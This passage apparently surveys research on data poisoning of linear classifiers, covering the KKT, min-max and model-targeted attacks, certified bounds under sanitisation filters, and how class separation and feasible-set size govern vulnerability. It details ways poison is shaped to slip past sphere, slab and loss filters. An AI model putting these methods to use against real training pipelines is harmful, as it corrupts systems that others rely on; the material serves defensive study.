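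For an SVM the proof is short. Take the $j$ poisoned points that have label $+1$ and a margin below 1 under the final model. Their gradients sum to $-j$ times their average position. That average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and its margin is the average of their margins, so it is also below 1. Replacing the $j$ points with $j$ copies of their average leaves the total gradient unchanged, so the learner picks the same model. The same argument works for the label $-1$. Points with margins above 1 have no gradient, so the attacker can drop them. A point with a margin of exactly 1 may contribute only part of its gradient, so the theorem allows fractional copies.

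In logistic regression, each point's gradient is also weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so the merged point lies at a weighted average of the original points. Take a model with a single weight of 1 and two poisoned points with label $+1$, at $x=-2$ and $x=2$. Their gradients have weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the weighted average is $x=-1.52$. The gradient of a point there has a weight of 0.82, so 1.22 copies of it produce the same total gradient as the original two points. Koh and colleagues show that merging points in this way never increases the number needed.

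On the Enron spam data, $\varepsilon=3\%$ means 124 poisoned emails, each represented by more than 5,000 word counts. The theorem lets the attacker search for two distinct emails to copy instead of 124. For a linear SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ distinct points are enough. A learner could delete repeated examples, but the attacker can get around this by adding a little noise to each copy.

### Which targets are within reach

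A target may need more poison than the attacker's budget allows. Suppose that every clean example has a single feature, with $x=1$ for label $+1$ and $x=-1$ for label $-1$. The learner uses hinge loss with $\lambda=0.1$, and the feasible set allows any $x$ between $-5$ and 5. The clean model has a weight of 1. Any negative weight misclassifies every clean example, so targets of $-0.1$ and $-0.5$ do the same harm, but they cost very different amounts:

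- For the target $-0.1$, $v=-1.01$. A poisoned point at $x=5$ with label $-1$ has a gradient of 5, so the attacker needs $\varepsilon=1.01/5$, or 20.2%.
- For the target $-0.5$, $v=-1.05$. The point at $x=5$ would now have a margin of 2.5 and no gradient. The farthest useful position is $x=2$, so the attacker needs $\varepsilon=1.05/2$, or 52.5%.

In general, if no feasible point has a loss gradient longer than $G$, the attacker needs $\varepsilon\ge\lVert v\rVert_2/G$. Meeting this bound does not guarantee success, because $-v/\varepsilon$ must also be an average of gradients that feasible points can produce. A filter that blocks the required direction therefore prevents the attacker from reaching the target at that budget.

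An attacker should look for a target that has a high test error but still fits the clean data fairly well, since otherwise the learner will find some other model with a lower total loss. Koh and colleagues use a simple heuristic. They take the test examples that the clean model fits worst, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data and train on the result. The new model tends to have a high test error because it has learned wrong labels. Let $D_{\text{flip}}$ be the flipped copies and $\hat\theta_c$ the clean model. Because $\theta^*$ minimises the loss on the enlarged set, and leaving the penalty aside,

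$$L(D_c,\theta^*)\le L(D_c,\hat\theta_c)+L(D_{\text{flip}},\hat\theta_c).$$

The last term is small because the clean model's predictions for these examples already differed from their original labels, so the model fits the flipped labels well.

Varying the number of copies and the loss threshold gave 99 candidate targets on the Enron data. Koh and colleagues dropped every candidate for which another had both higher test error and lower training loss, then ran an attack with each of the remaining 48. The best attacks did not always reach their targets, because falling short of a very inaccurate model sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less inaccurate one. The heuristic does not take the learner's filters into account, so it could fail against a filter that rules out all the points its targets need.

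### Filters as constraints

A sanitisation filter computes some statistics $\beta$ from the training data, such as the class centroids, and gives every point a score $s_\beta(x,y)$. It discards the points whose scores exceed a threshold. The points that survive form a feasible set $\mathcal F_\beta$, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|=\varepsilon n,\quad D_p\subseteq\mathcal F_\beta,\quad \beta=B(D_c\cup D_p),$$

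where $B$ is the procedure that fits the filter and $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on $D_c\cup D_p$. This version assumes that the filter removes no clean examples. Koh and colleagues note that the assumption favours the learner, because a clever attacker might make the filter throw out useful data.

The constraint is circular because the poison helps determine the filter it must pass. But with $\varepsilon$ at 3% or less, the poison hardly moves the class centroids, so Koh and colleagues could compute $\beta$ from the clean data and hold it fixed. Updating $\beta$ during the attack raised the error on the Enron data by only a few more percentage points.

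The attack was tested against five filters. The sphere and slab filters directly give convex constraints on $x$. The third filter discards the points with the highest loss, so its feasible set depends on the model that the attack is trying to produce. This is a problem for the gradient method, but an attacker who has chosen a target model $\theta^*$ knows roughly what that model will be. The constraint becomes $\ell(z,\theta^*)\le\tau$, which is linear in $x$ for the hinge loss.

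The other two filters detect isolated points. One measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and the other measures the distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data. A large group of identical points passes the nearest-neighbour filter because the copies are one another's neighbours, and it can also pull the subspace towards itself. In the experiments with the gradient attack, these two filters gave no protection beyond that of the others.

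Text needs one more constraint, because word counts are whole numbers. The attacker can solve for fractional counts and then round at random, so that a count of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The average count stays the same, but the average of the squared count rises from 0.09 to 0.3, and these increases add up over thousands of words and push emails outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding, a constraint they can write as linear inequalities.

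### A bound that covers every attack

Steinhardt and colleagues used the same description of filters for a different purpose, which was to limit what any attacker could do. Their learner restricts the length of $\theta$ instead of penalising it. The bound starts from the total loss, which is never below the clean loss and which the learner makes as small as possible:

$$\frac1n L(D_c,\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac1n L(D_c\cup D_p,\hat\theta)\ =\ \min_\theta\frac1n L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta)\ \le\ M,$$

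$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\ \min_\theta\ \frac1n L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta).$$

Computing $M$ directly would still mean searching over all possible sets of poisoned points. The next step is to swap the minimum and the maximum. In $M$ the learner responds to the attacker. After the swap the attacker responds to the learner, which can only help the attacker, so the swapped value is at least $M$.

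The swap also simplifies the attacker's choice. Once $\theta$ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total without affecting the others, so the attacker does best by putting all of them at the single worst feasible location. This gives

$$M\le\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\frac1n L(D_c,\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

$U(\theta)$ is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the worst feasible loss. It is an upper bound for every $\theta$, so stopping the minimization early gives a looser bound that still holds. It is also convex in $\theta$ for any feasible set.

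In the one-feature example, suppose that the learner keeps the weight between $-1$ and 1 and that $\varepsilon=3\%$. At a weight of 1, the clean loss is zero and the worst feasible point has a loss of 6, so the bound on clean loss is $U=0.18$. Each mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can make the model misclassify more than 18% of the clean examples. In fact, no attack can make it misclassify any, because the poisoned points' gradients add up to at most 0.15, against 1 from the clean data, so the weight stays at 1. All of the 0.18 comes from poisoned points that the learner does not fit. The bound is tight only if the learner ends up fitting the poison well.

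To lower $U$ step by step, Steinhardt and colleagues repeat the following $\varepsilon n$ times:

1. Find the feasible point $z_t$ with the highest loss under the current model $\theta_t$, and add it to a candidate attack.
2. Compute $U(\theta_t)$, and keep the lowest value so far as the upper bound $U^*$.
3. Move the model a small step that reduces the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on $z_t$.

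The procedure yields a bound and an attack together, and the theory of online learning shows how close they must be. Let $f_t(\theta)=\frac1n L(D_c,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_t,\theta)$. Since $z_t$ is the worst point for $\theta_t$, $f_t(\theta_t)$ equals $U(\theta_t)$, which is at least $U^*$. For any fixed $\theta$, the average of $f_t(\theta)$ over all $\varepsilon n$ rounds is exactly $\frac1n L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta)$. The regret is the amount by which the sum of $f_t(\theta_t)$ exceeds the sum for the best fixed model, so

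$$U^*-\min_\theta\frac1n L(D_c\cup D_p,\theta)\ \le\ \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

For the update Steinhardt and colleagues use, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. With enough poisoned points, the candidate attack therefore causes nearly the largest total loss any attack could.

### What the certificate assumes

The bound applies to the clean training loss of a learner who keeps all the clean data. Extending it to the test loss of a real learner requires two approximations, and the certificate does not guarantee that either is accurate.

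The first is that a model's average loss on fresh examples is close to its loss on the clean training data. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a theorem that, with probability $1-\delta$, limits the difference to

$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac4n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the largest length allowed for $\theta$ and $R$ is the length of the longest feature vector. A model can give an example a margin of 1 only if $\rho R$ is at least 1. At 95% confidence, the allowance is therefore at least 0.03 for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and at least 0.08 for the 1,800 images of dogs and fish (Dogfish). Those amounts are large beside the bounds that the method produced for these datasets, so the theorem alone would support only weaker guarantees.

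The second approximation is that the model barely changes when the filter removes some clean examples. This is reasonable for a mild filter but less so for a strict one, such as Steinhardt and colleagues' example of a filter that removes 30% of the data.

The calculation also needs the clean data, which a learner under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to test a filter on known datasets before deployment.

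### Filters that the attacker cannot move, and filters that it can

The first experiments used an oracle filter, which combines the sphere and the slab and knows the true class centroids. With $\varepsilon=30\%$, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error of an SVM above 4% on either image dataset. The certified upper bound was 10% for Dogfish and, as already mentioned, 7% for MNIST-1-7. A better attack might exceed 4%, but the certified bounds cover every attack, subject to the two approximations. On these datasets, the candidate attack almost reached the bound on total loss, while gradient ascent and label flipping did noticeably less damage.

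Text was much easier to attack, apparently because its many irrelevant features give the attacker more freedom to construct points that pass the filter. On the IMDB film reviews, the candidate attack with $\varepsilon=3\%$ raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. The bounds for text were also much looser. Steinhardt and colleagues computed them by letting word counts take fractional values, which allows impossible documents, and their methods for finding whole-number attacks were only approximate.

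A filter fitted to the poisoned data gave much weaker protection at $\varepsilon=30\%$. The attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%, in addition to causing the 40% error on MNIST-1-7 already described. Most of the poison sat at one location and pulled the centroid of its class towards it, which rotated the line between the two centroids and the slab along with it. The slab then admitted points far outside the original feasible set. On MNIST-1-7 the filter still worked for small budgets, with a computed bound of 0.12 on the training loss for $\varepsilon$ up to 5%.

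The bound is harder to compute when the poison can move the filter, because the poisoned points no longer act independently. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, for an SVM, poison at four locations is enough to produce the worst case. They find those locations with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle well, but choose how much poison to put at each one by random sampling. Sampling can miss the worst split, so this bound is less reliable than the one for the oracle filter.

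Koh and colleagues later ran their gradient attack on MNIST-1-7 with the same 30% budget. It raised the error by 1.1 points when they fixed the filter in advance and by 7.5 points when they updated it during the attack, compared with 39 points for the specialised method. They suggest poor tuning as one possible reason for the smaller increases. An evaluation that used only the gradient attack would have made the fitted filter look far safer than it is.

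### Steering the worst-case attack towards a target

Koh and colleagues argue that attackers are unlikely to control 30% of the data, and they found that the attack obtained by minimising $U$ has a weakness when $\varepsilon$ is small. The attack chooses points with the highest possible loss, which the learner may leave misclassified, as in the one-feature example. The total loss is then high but the clean loss is not. A filter that discards high-loss points can also catch them easily. Against that filter, the original attack raised the error on the Enron data to only 10%, even with the improved rounding.

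Their remedy combines the attack with a target model. At every step the attacker still looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only among feasible points whose loss under the target is at most 0.25. Training on these points moves the learned model towards the target. Once it reaches the target, the points have low loss, so the loss filter does not remove them. Koh and colleagues call this the min-max attack. The table gives the test error of an SVM with $\varepsilon=3\%$. The learner applied each of the five filters separately, removing 5% of each class, and each figure is the lowest error across the five. The clean model's error was 3% on the Enron data and 12% on the IMDB data.

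| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with a target | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The IMDB result is not directly comparable with the earlier rise to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate that attack with an oracle filter that keeps only 70% of the clean data, while Koh and colleagues used milder filters fitted to the poisoned data.

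The min-max attack also chooses labels automatically, so it extends to many classes. With $\varepsilon=3\%$, it raised the error of a ten-class digit classifier from 7.5% to 13.7%. But it uses training loss as a stand-in for test loss, so it suits only indiscriminate attacks. The KKT attack can also target particular inputs.

The results also depend on what the attacker knows, since the attacker uses the test set to choose among candidate targets. Koh and colleagues tested attacks that were designed for the wrong learner. They designed the poison for an SVM trained to the exact minimum, then had the learner either stop after a single pass through the data or use logistic loss. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now removed much of the damage. An attacker who sets the loss limit for the wrong model can produce points that the actual model fits badly.

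### Adding points until the target is close

The KKT attack comes with no guarantee that the learner will end up near the target, and the attacker has to fix the number of points in advance. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, remove both limitations. Their attacker trains a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and all the poison so far, and then adds the point that maximises

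$$\ell(x,y;\theta_t)-\ell(x,y;\theta^*).$$

The current model fits this point badly and the target model fits it well, so the next round of training tends to move the current model towards the target. Subtracting the target's loss serves the same purpose as the limit of 0.25 in the min-max attack.

Suya and colleagues measure the distance to the target by the largest value of this difference over all allowed points. Let $J(\theta)=L(D_c,\theta)+\frac{n\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ be the learner's total objective on the clean data. They prove that at least one of the first $T$ models is within a distance

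$$\frac{J(\theta^*)-J(\hat\theta_c)+\alpha(T)}{\gamma\,T}$$

of the target. Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the target, and $\alpha(T)$ is a regret, which for an SVM or a penalised logistic regression grows no faster than $\log T$. The distance therefore falls to zero as the attacker adds points. It falls sooner for targets that fit the clean data well, which supports the heuristic that Koh and colleagues use to choose them. The theorem as printed leaves the penalty out of $J$, but the proof includes it. It also requires that some training set could produce the target.

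The same comparison of losses gives a minimum number of points. For the learner to pick $\theta^*$, no rival model $\theta$ may have a lower total. The rival starts with an advantage of $J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)$ on the clean data, and each poisoned point can reduce that advantage by no more than the largest difference in loss. The number of poisoned points $k$ must therefore satisfy

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)}{\max_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)-\ell(x,y;\theta^*)\big]}$$

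for every rival that fits the clean data better than the target. The version that Suya and colleagues prove has a small extra term in the denominator, because their learner averages the loss over the poisoned points too. In the one-feature example with the target $-0.1$, using the clean model as the rival shows that the attacker needs a budget of at least 19.1%. Rivals closer to the target raise this to 20.2%, exactly the amount that the cancellation condition gave. In practice, the attacker tries every intermediate model as a rival and keeps the highest bound.

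Suya and colleagues tested the attack without a filter. One task used census records, and the attacker wanted an SVM to classify a cluster of low earners as high earners. In the other tasks, the attacker aimed for a given overall error. The lower bounds apply to the model the attack actually produced, and the percentages give the number of poisoning points relative to the size of the clean training set.

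| Data | Target | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, first cluster | Whole cluster wrong | 1,866 (11.9%) | 1,667 (10.6%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% error | 1,737 (13.4%) | 874 (6.7%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% error | 5,458 (42.0%) | 3,850 (29.6%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% error | 6,192 (47.6%) | 4,904 (37.7%) |
| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish | 20% error | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |
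| Dogfish | 30% error | 169 (9.4%) | 83 (4.6%) |

On the census data, the attack used only 12% more points than the minimum. On Dogfish it used about twice the minimum, so a more efficient attack may exist.

The comparison exposed problems with the KKT attack that the earlier SVM experiments had not. On the census cluster, the KKT attack left 1.1% of the group correctly classified when it used 80% of the points, but 15.4% when it used all of them. Suya and colleagues think this happened because the attack tries to reproduce the target model exactly with fewer points than that requires. For indiscriminate attacks on SVMs, the two methods did about equally well. Against logistic regression, where the KKT objective is no longer convex, the KKT attack failed almost completely. With 181 poisoned points on Dogfish, the model's test error was 0.5% under the KKT attack and 27.5% under the new one.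 Logistic loss also makes the new attack's search harder. Because that search may miss the largest difference in loss, Suya and colleagues report no lower bounds for logistic regression.

A lower bound of this kind applies to the amount of poison needed to produce one particular model, and a different model with the same error might need less. On MNIST-1-7, the first 347 images of the attack aimed at 5% error raised the SVM's error to 2.9%. The gradient attack of Koh and colleagues reached 4% with about 130 images against a learner that used other filters but not the slab filter. The two groups may have used different penalties, but the comparison suggests that an attacker can cause the same error with less poison than the heuristic targets require.

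## When the decision boundary shifts and when it reverses

Steering a linear SVM to a target model with 10% error took a poisoning budget of 1.8% on Dogfish and 42% on MNIST-1-7. Either the digits are much harder to poison, or the attack falls much further short of the worst case on them. To investigate this, Suya and colleagues (2023) solved a small version of the problem exactly, then measured the quantities that mattered in it on real datasets.

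### The worst attack on a distribution

For a given training set, the optimal attack is the feasible poison that produces the highest test error. It depends on which clean examples the learner happened to draw, so Suya and colleagues also define an optimal attack on the distribution $p$ itself. The attacker chooses a distribution $q$ of poisoned points inside the feasible set $\mathcal F$ and an amount $\delta$ of them:

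$$\max_{q,\ 0\le\delta\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{err}(\theta_q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_q=\arg\min_\theta\big\{\mathbb E_p[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb E_q[\ell]\big\}.$$

The two definitions agree when there is enough data. If every model's average loss on the sample is within $\kappa$ of its expected loss, the two worst-case errors differ by at most $2\rho\sqrt{\kappa/\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the strong convexity constant of the loss and $\rho$ limits how fast the test error changes with the parameters. The guarantee is weak for models with very small weights, because small changes in their parameters can move the decision boundary a lot, which makes $\rho$ large.

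When the clean data are themselves feasible, it is easy to prove that an attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget. The attacker can use any unused budget to add points that imitate the mixture of clean and poisoned data already in the training set, which leaves the learner's choice of model unchanged. An optimal attack therefore never does less damage with a larger budget. Several published attacks did less damage with a larger budget on the Enron data, so they cannot have been optimal.

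### Two classes on a line

The solved case has one feature, $x$, and two equally common classes. Examples with label $-1$ follow a normal distribution with mean $-a$, and examples with label $+1$ follow one with mean $a$. Both distributions have standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the sigmoid in this section). The learner minimises hinge loss for the score $wx+b$, but the slope $w$ can only be $1$ or $-1$. The attacker may use either label and any $x$ between $-u$ and $u$.

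The learner chooses between an upright classifier, with $w=1$, and a reversed one, with $w=-1$. On clean data, it picks the upright classifier with its threshold at zero. The attacker can shift that threshold or make the reversed classifier's training loss lower than the upright one's.

Only two kinds of poisoned point matter for either purpose, $(-u,+1)$ and $(u,-1)$. For the upright classifier, the derivative of a point's hinge loss with respect to $b$ is $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, depending only on the label and on whether the margin is below 1. The attacker can therefore move each point to $(-u,+1)$ if it pushes $b$ up and to $(u,-1)$ if it pushes $b$ down, and divide the rest equally between the two. This leaves the threshold unchanged and makes the upright classifier's loss on the poison as high as the feasible set allows. The reversed classifier fits both points with no loss, provided $u\ge1$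 and its threshold is at zero.

To calculate the largest shift, let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The clean loss of the upright classifier changes with the bias at the rate

$$g(b)=\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-a+1}{\sigma}\right)-\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{-b-a+1}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is half the difference between the shares of the two classes that have margins below 1. The poison can balance a rate of at most $\varepsilon$, which it does when all of it lies at one of the two points. The largest shift $s$ therefore satisfies $g(s)=\varepsilon$.

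Reversal depends on total loss. The clean losses of the upright and reversed classifiers, each with its threshold at zero, are $R(1-a)$ and $R(1+a)$, where

$$R(t)=t\,\Phi\!\left(\frac t\sigma\right)+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If the attacker puts half the poison at each point, the upright classifier pays an extra $\varepsilon(1+u)$ and the reversed one pays nothing. The worst-case error is therefore

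$$\begin{cases}\Phi(a/\sigma) & \text{if }\ \varepsilon(1+u)\ge R(1+a)-R(1-a),\\[4pt] \tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{s-a}{\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{-s-a}{\sigma}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The theorem that Suya and colleagues prove also covers classes whose midpoint is not zero, with extra terms in the condition for reversal.

### Two worked cases

The table applies the formulas with $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$.

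| | Means at ±2 | Means at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 2.28% | 30.9% |
| Largest shift of the threshold | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Error after the shift | 2.51% | 31.0% |
| Extra clean loss of the reversed classifier | 2.92 | 0.83 |
| Smallest $u$ that allows reversal | 57 | 16 |
| Error after reversal | 97.7% | 69.1% |

With the means at ±2, the clean loss is 0.083 for the upright classifier and 3.000 for the reversed one. The poison has to make up the difference of 2.917, so $1+u$ must be at least $2.917/0.05=58.3$.

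The attack is almost harmless unless it reverses the decision boundary, which is catastrophic. A shift adds only about 0.2 percentage points of error in both cases, far less than the budget of 5%, because the threshold starts where the error is lowest and small movements from there raise it only slightly. The position of the poison does not affect the shift, so a larger feasible set does not help the attacker until $u$ is large enough for reversal, at which point the error jumps.

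When the means are at ±2, nearly all the clean examples lie within 5 of zero, so reversal requires poison about eleven times as far out. When the means are at ±0.5, nearly all of them lie within 3.5 of zero, and poison less than five times as far out is enough. A filter that rejected everything beyond 10 would prevent reversal in both cases. A larger budget reduces the required values of $u$, which fall to 28 and 7 when $\varepsilon=10\%$.

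Greater separation between the classes protects against reversal but does not always make a shift less harmful. The threshold moves further when the means are at ±2 than at ±0.5 because fewer clean examples have margins near 1 to limit the movement. With the means at ±4, the shift raises the error by 0.56 percentage points, more than in either case in the table, although the final error is still only 0.56%.

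### When the learner can choose the slope

A real SVM can choose any slope, and Suya and colleagues leave that case to future work. The point at which an evenly divided attack succeeds is nevertheless easy to calculate. At $w=0$ and $b=0$, every example has a margin of zero, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to the slope is

$$-a+\varepsilon u .$$

If this is positive, the loss falls as the slope becomes negative. Because the loss is convex, its minimum must lie at a negative slope. The decision boundary therefore reverses once $u$ exceeds $a/\varepsilon$, which is 40 for means at ±2 and 10 for means at ±0.5. A quadratic penalty does not change this condition, since its derivative at zero is zero. Restricting the slope to ±1 raised the required values to 57 and 16, which made the learner look more robust than it is.

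When the slope is free, poisoning can also cause intermediate damage. Suppose the means are at ±2 and the attacker puts all the poison at $(u,-1)$. Without a penalty, the test error is 2.6% at $u=30$ and 3.5% at $u=35$. Beyond about $u=36$, the learner sets the slope to zero and labels everything $-1$, for an error of 50%. The slope shrinks as $u$ approaches this value because a shallow slope reduces the loss on the extreme points. The threshold is $-b/w$, so when the slope is shallow, a small change in the bias moves the threshold a long way.

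Suya and colleagues observed similar behaviour in simulations with 10,000 training examples, class means at $-10$ and $0$, and $\varepsilon=3\%$. Once $u$ was large enough, the error rose with $u$, and rose more when the classes were broad relative to the distance between them. The 2011 paper *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* calls the same shrinkage in logistic regression "implosion breakdown" and shows five or ten outliers pulling a fitted slope towards zero. With an $L_1$ penalty, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero, such shrinkage can make the learner discard a relevant feature.

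Suya and colleagues also tested the exact theorem in simulations, with $u=20$ and a range of values for $\sigma$. The predicted and measured errors both fell as the classes became narrower. When the classes were broad, however, the best published attack did slightly better than the supposedly optimal one. They attribute this to numerical error in inverting $g$. It may also have happened because they left the slope unconstrained during training and rescaled it only afterwards.

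### Measuring separation and size in many dimensions

With many features, Suya and colleagues project everything onto the weight vector $w$ of the clean model, which turns each example into a single score. They then define three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Sep}_w=\big|\mathbb E_+[w^\top x]-\mathbb E_-[w^\top x]\big|,\qquad \mathrm{SD}_w=\sqrt{p_+\mathrm{Var}_+[w^\top x]+p_-\mathrm{Var}_-[w^\top x]},$$

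$$\mathrm{Size}_w=\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}w^\top x-\min_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}w^\top x .$$

The subscripts + and − refer to the two classes, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are their shares of the data. Projected separability (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Projected standard deviation (SD) measures the spread within the classes, and projected constraint size (Size) is the range of scores that a poisoned point can have. Doubling the weights doubles all three without changing any prediction, so comparisons between datasets use the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with higher values of both ratios should be more robust.

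In the one-feature case, Sep/SD is $2a/\sigma$ and Sep/Size is $a/u$. The condition for reversal with a free slope, $u>a/\varepsilon$, therefore becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Sep}}{\mathrm{Size}}<\varepsilon .$$

This shows why the size of the feasible set matters only relative to the class separation and the budget. It is not a theorem when there are many features, because the learner can then use other directions, and the attacker has to deal with those too.

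Worst-case results about noisy data involve a similar ratio. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* reviews earlier proofs that hinge loss can tolerate a corrupted share proportional to the permitted error times the margin between the classes, and that no convex surrogate can do much better. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019), the points lie within distance 1 of the origin, and every convex surrogate can have an error on the order of the noise level divided by the margin. The noise there is wrong labels rather than injected points, but the margin relative to the size of the region plays much the same role as Sep/Size.

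*Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) shows that hinge loss can miss the best boundary even when the points are spread evenly over a disc and labels are rarely wrong. According to the paper, an earlier proof that hinge loss can fail relied instead on its sensitivity to errors far from the boundary.

### A bound for any linear learner

The three quantities also help explain an upper bound that applies beyond normal distributions. Let $\theta_c$ be the model that minimises the expected loss on clean data, with weights $w_c$, and let $\theta_p$ be the model under the optimal attack. Then

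$$\mathrm{err}(\theta_p)\ \le\ \mathbb E_p[\ell(\theta_c)]+\varepsilon\,\ell\big(-\mathrm{Size}_{w_c}(\mathcal F)\big).$$

The last factor is the loss at a margin of $-\mathrm{Size}$, which is $1+\mathrm{Size}$ for the hinge loss. The result follows from the bound $U(\theta)$ of Steinhardt and colleagues, with $\theta=\theta_c$ and expected loss in place of training loss. If the clean boundary passes through the feasible set, no feasible point has a margin below $-\mathrm{Size}$ under $\theta_c$.

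The bound requires a surrogate loss that is never below the error, so logistic loss must first be divided by $\log 2$. High separability and low spread reduce the bound's first term, and a small feasible set reduces the second.

The bound can be very loose. With means at ±2, $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $u=5$, the restricted learner has a clean loss of 0.083 and Size is 10. The bound is $0.083+0.05\times11$, or 63%, but the exact worst-case error is 2.5%. As in the earlier example, much of the gap comes from loss on poisoned points that the learner does not fit.

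Replacing the clean model with whichever model gives the lowest bound helps, but on real datasets the bound is still far above the error from the best attack. At $\varepsilon=3\%$, Suya and colleagues computed an approximate upper bound of 20.1% on the error for MNIST-1-7, where the best attack reached 3.6%. For Dogfish, the figures were 34.9% and 8.7%. Steinhardt and colleagues certified an upper bound of 7% for MNIST-1-7 at ten times the budget, but they used an oracle filter that made the feasible set much smaller. Nobody has ruled out a much stronger attack on MNIST-1-7 without such a filter.

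### Seven benchmark datasets

Suya and colleagues ran the gradient, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks on linear SVMs at $\varepsilon=3\%$, with no filter. The table gives the best attack's result on each dataset. Filtered Enron is the Enron data without the 3% of emails nearest the clean boundary, and Adult contains census records.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
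|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate the three datasets with the smallest rises from the other four better than the clean error does. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest rise, while Adult has the highest clean error and one of the smallest rises. The four attacks usually did about equally well on a given dataset, which suggests that the differences between datasets do not come from the weakness of one method. Logistic regression gave a similar pattern, with rises ranging from 1.8 points on MNIST 1–7 to 33.1 on Enron.

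Enron's Sep/Size ratio of 0.01 is also below the budget of 0.03, as the one-feature rule requires for reversal. The ratio for MNIST 1–7 is almost eight times the budget. But the attack on Enron produced an error of 34.8%, while a complete reversal would produce an error above 50%.

Two of the entries depend heavily on how Suya and colleagues measured them. For Adult, they calculated the ratios only from test examples that the clean model classified correctly. On the full test set, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, even though the two datasets respond very differently to poisoning. They justify the choice by saying that, when the clean error is high, ratios for the full data track the final error instead of the rise in error. They also class Adult as robust, although its rise of 3.2 points is slightly above the 3% threshold for an effective attack.

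The attacker designed the poison for Dogfish with access to the test images, and the attack overfitted to them. At the full budget, the poisoned model had an error of 6.5% on the clean training data and 31.8% on the test data. Suya and colleagues therefore based their reported figure on both errors. If they had used test error alone, the rise would have been 31 points, and Dogfish would have seemed about as vulnerable as Enron.

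The seven datasets also provide few independent cases, since three are pairs of digits from the same collection and two are versions of the same emails. The IMDB film reviews fit the pattern only loosely. They have the lowest Sep/Size, at 0.002, but the error rises by 19.1 points, less than on Enron. The 19.1-point rise comes from attacks by Koh and colleagues against filtered learners, so it probably understates the damage without a filter.

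### Changing the separation and the size

A correlation across datasets cannot show that the two ratios cause the differences, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1–7 directly. They first let poisoned pixels range from 0 to $c$ instead of 0 to 1, which makes the images invalid but enlarges the feasible set without affecting the clean model.

| Largest pixel value $c$ | Sep/Size | Rise in error |
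|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

This is good evidence that size matters on its own, because the clean data and Sep/SD stay the same. A measure based only on the clean data, such as the one in the lethal dose conjecture about targeted attacks, would not reflect the effect. The error rises steadily, with no jump where Sep/Size falls below the budget of 0.03. Even at a ratio of 0.02, the error rises only half as much as Enron's, so low separability probably also contributes to Enron's vulnerability.

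Replacing digits far from the boundary with copies of digits near it, to reduce separability, lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and increased the rise in error from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error hardly changed. Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separability. But enlarging the pixel range until Sep/Size reached 0.12 had produced a rise of only 3.6 points, which suggests that the lower separability accounts for most of the additional error.

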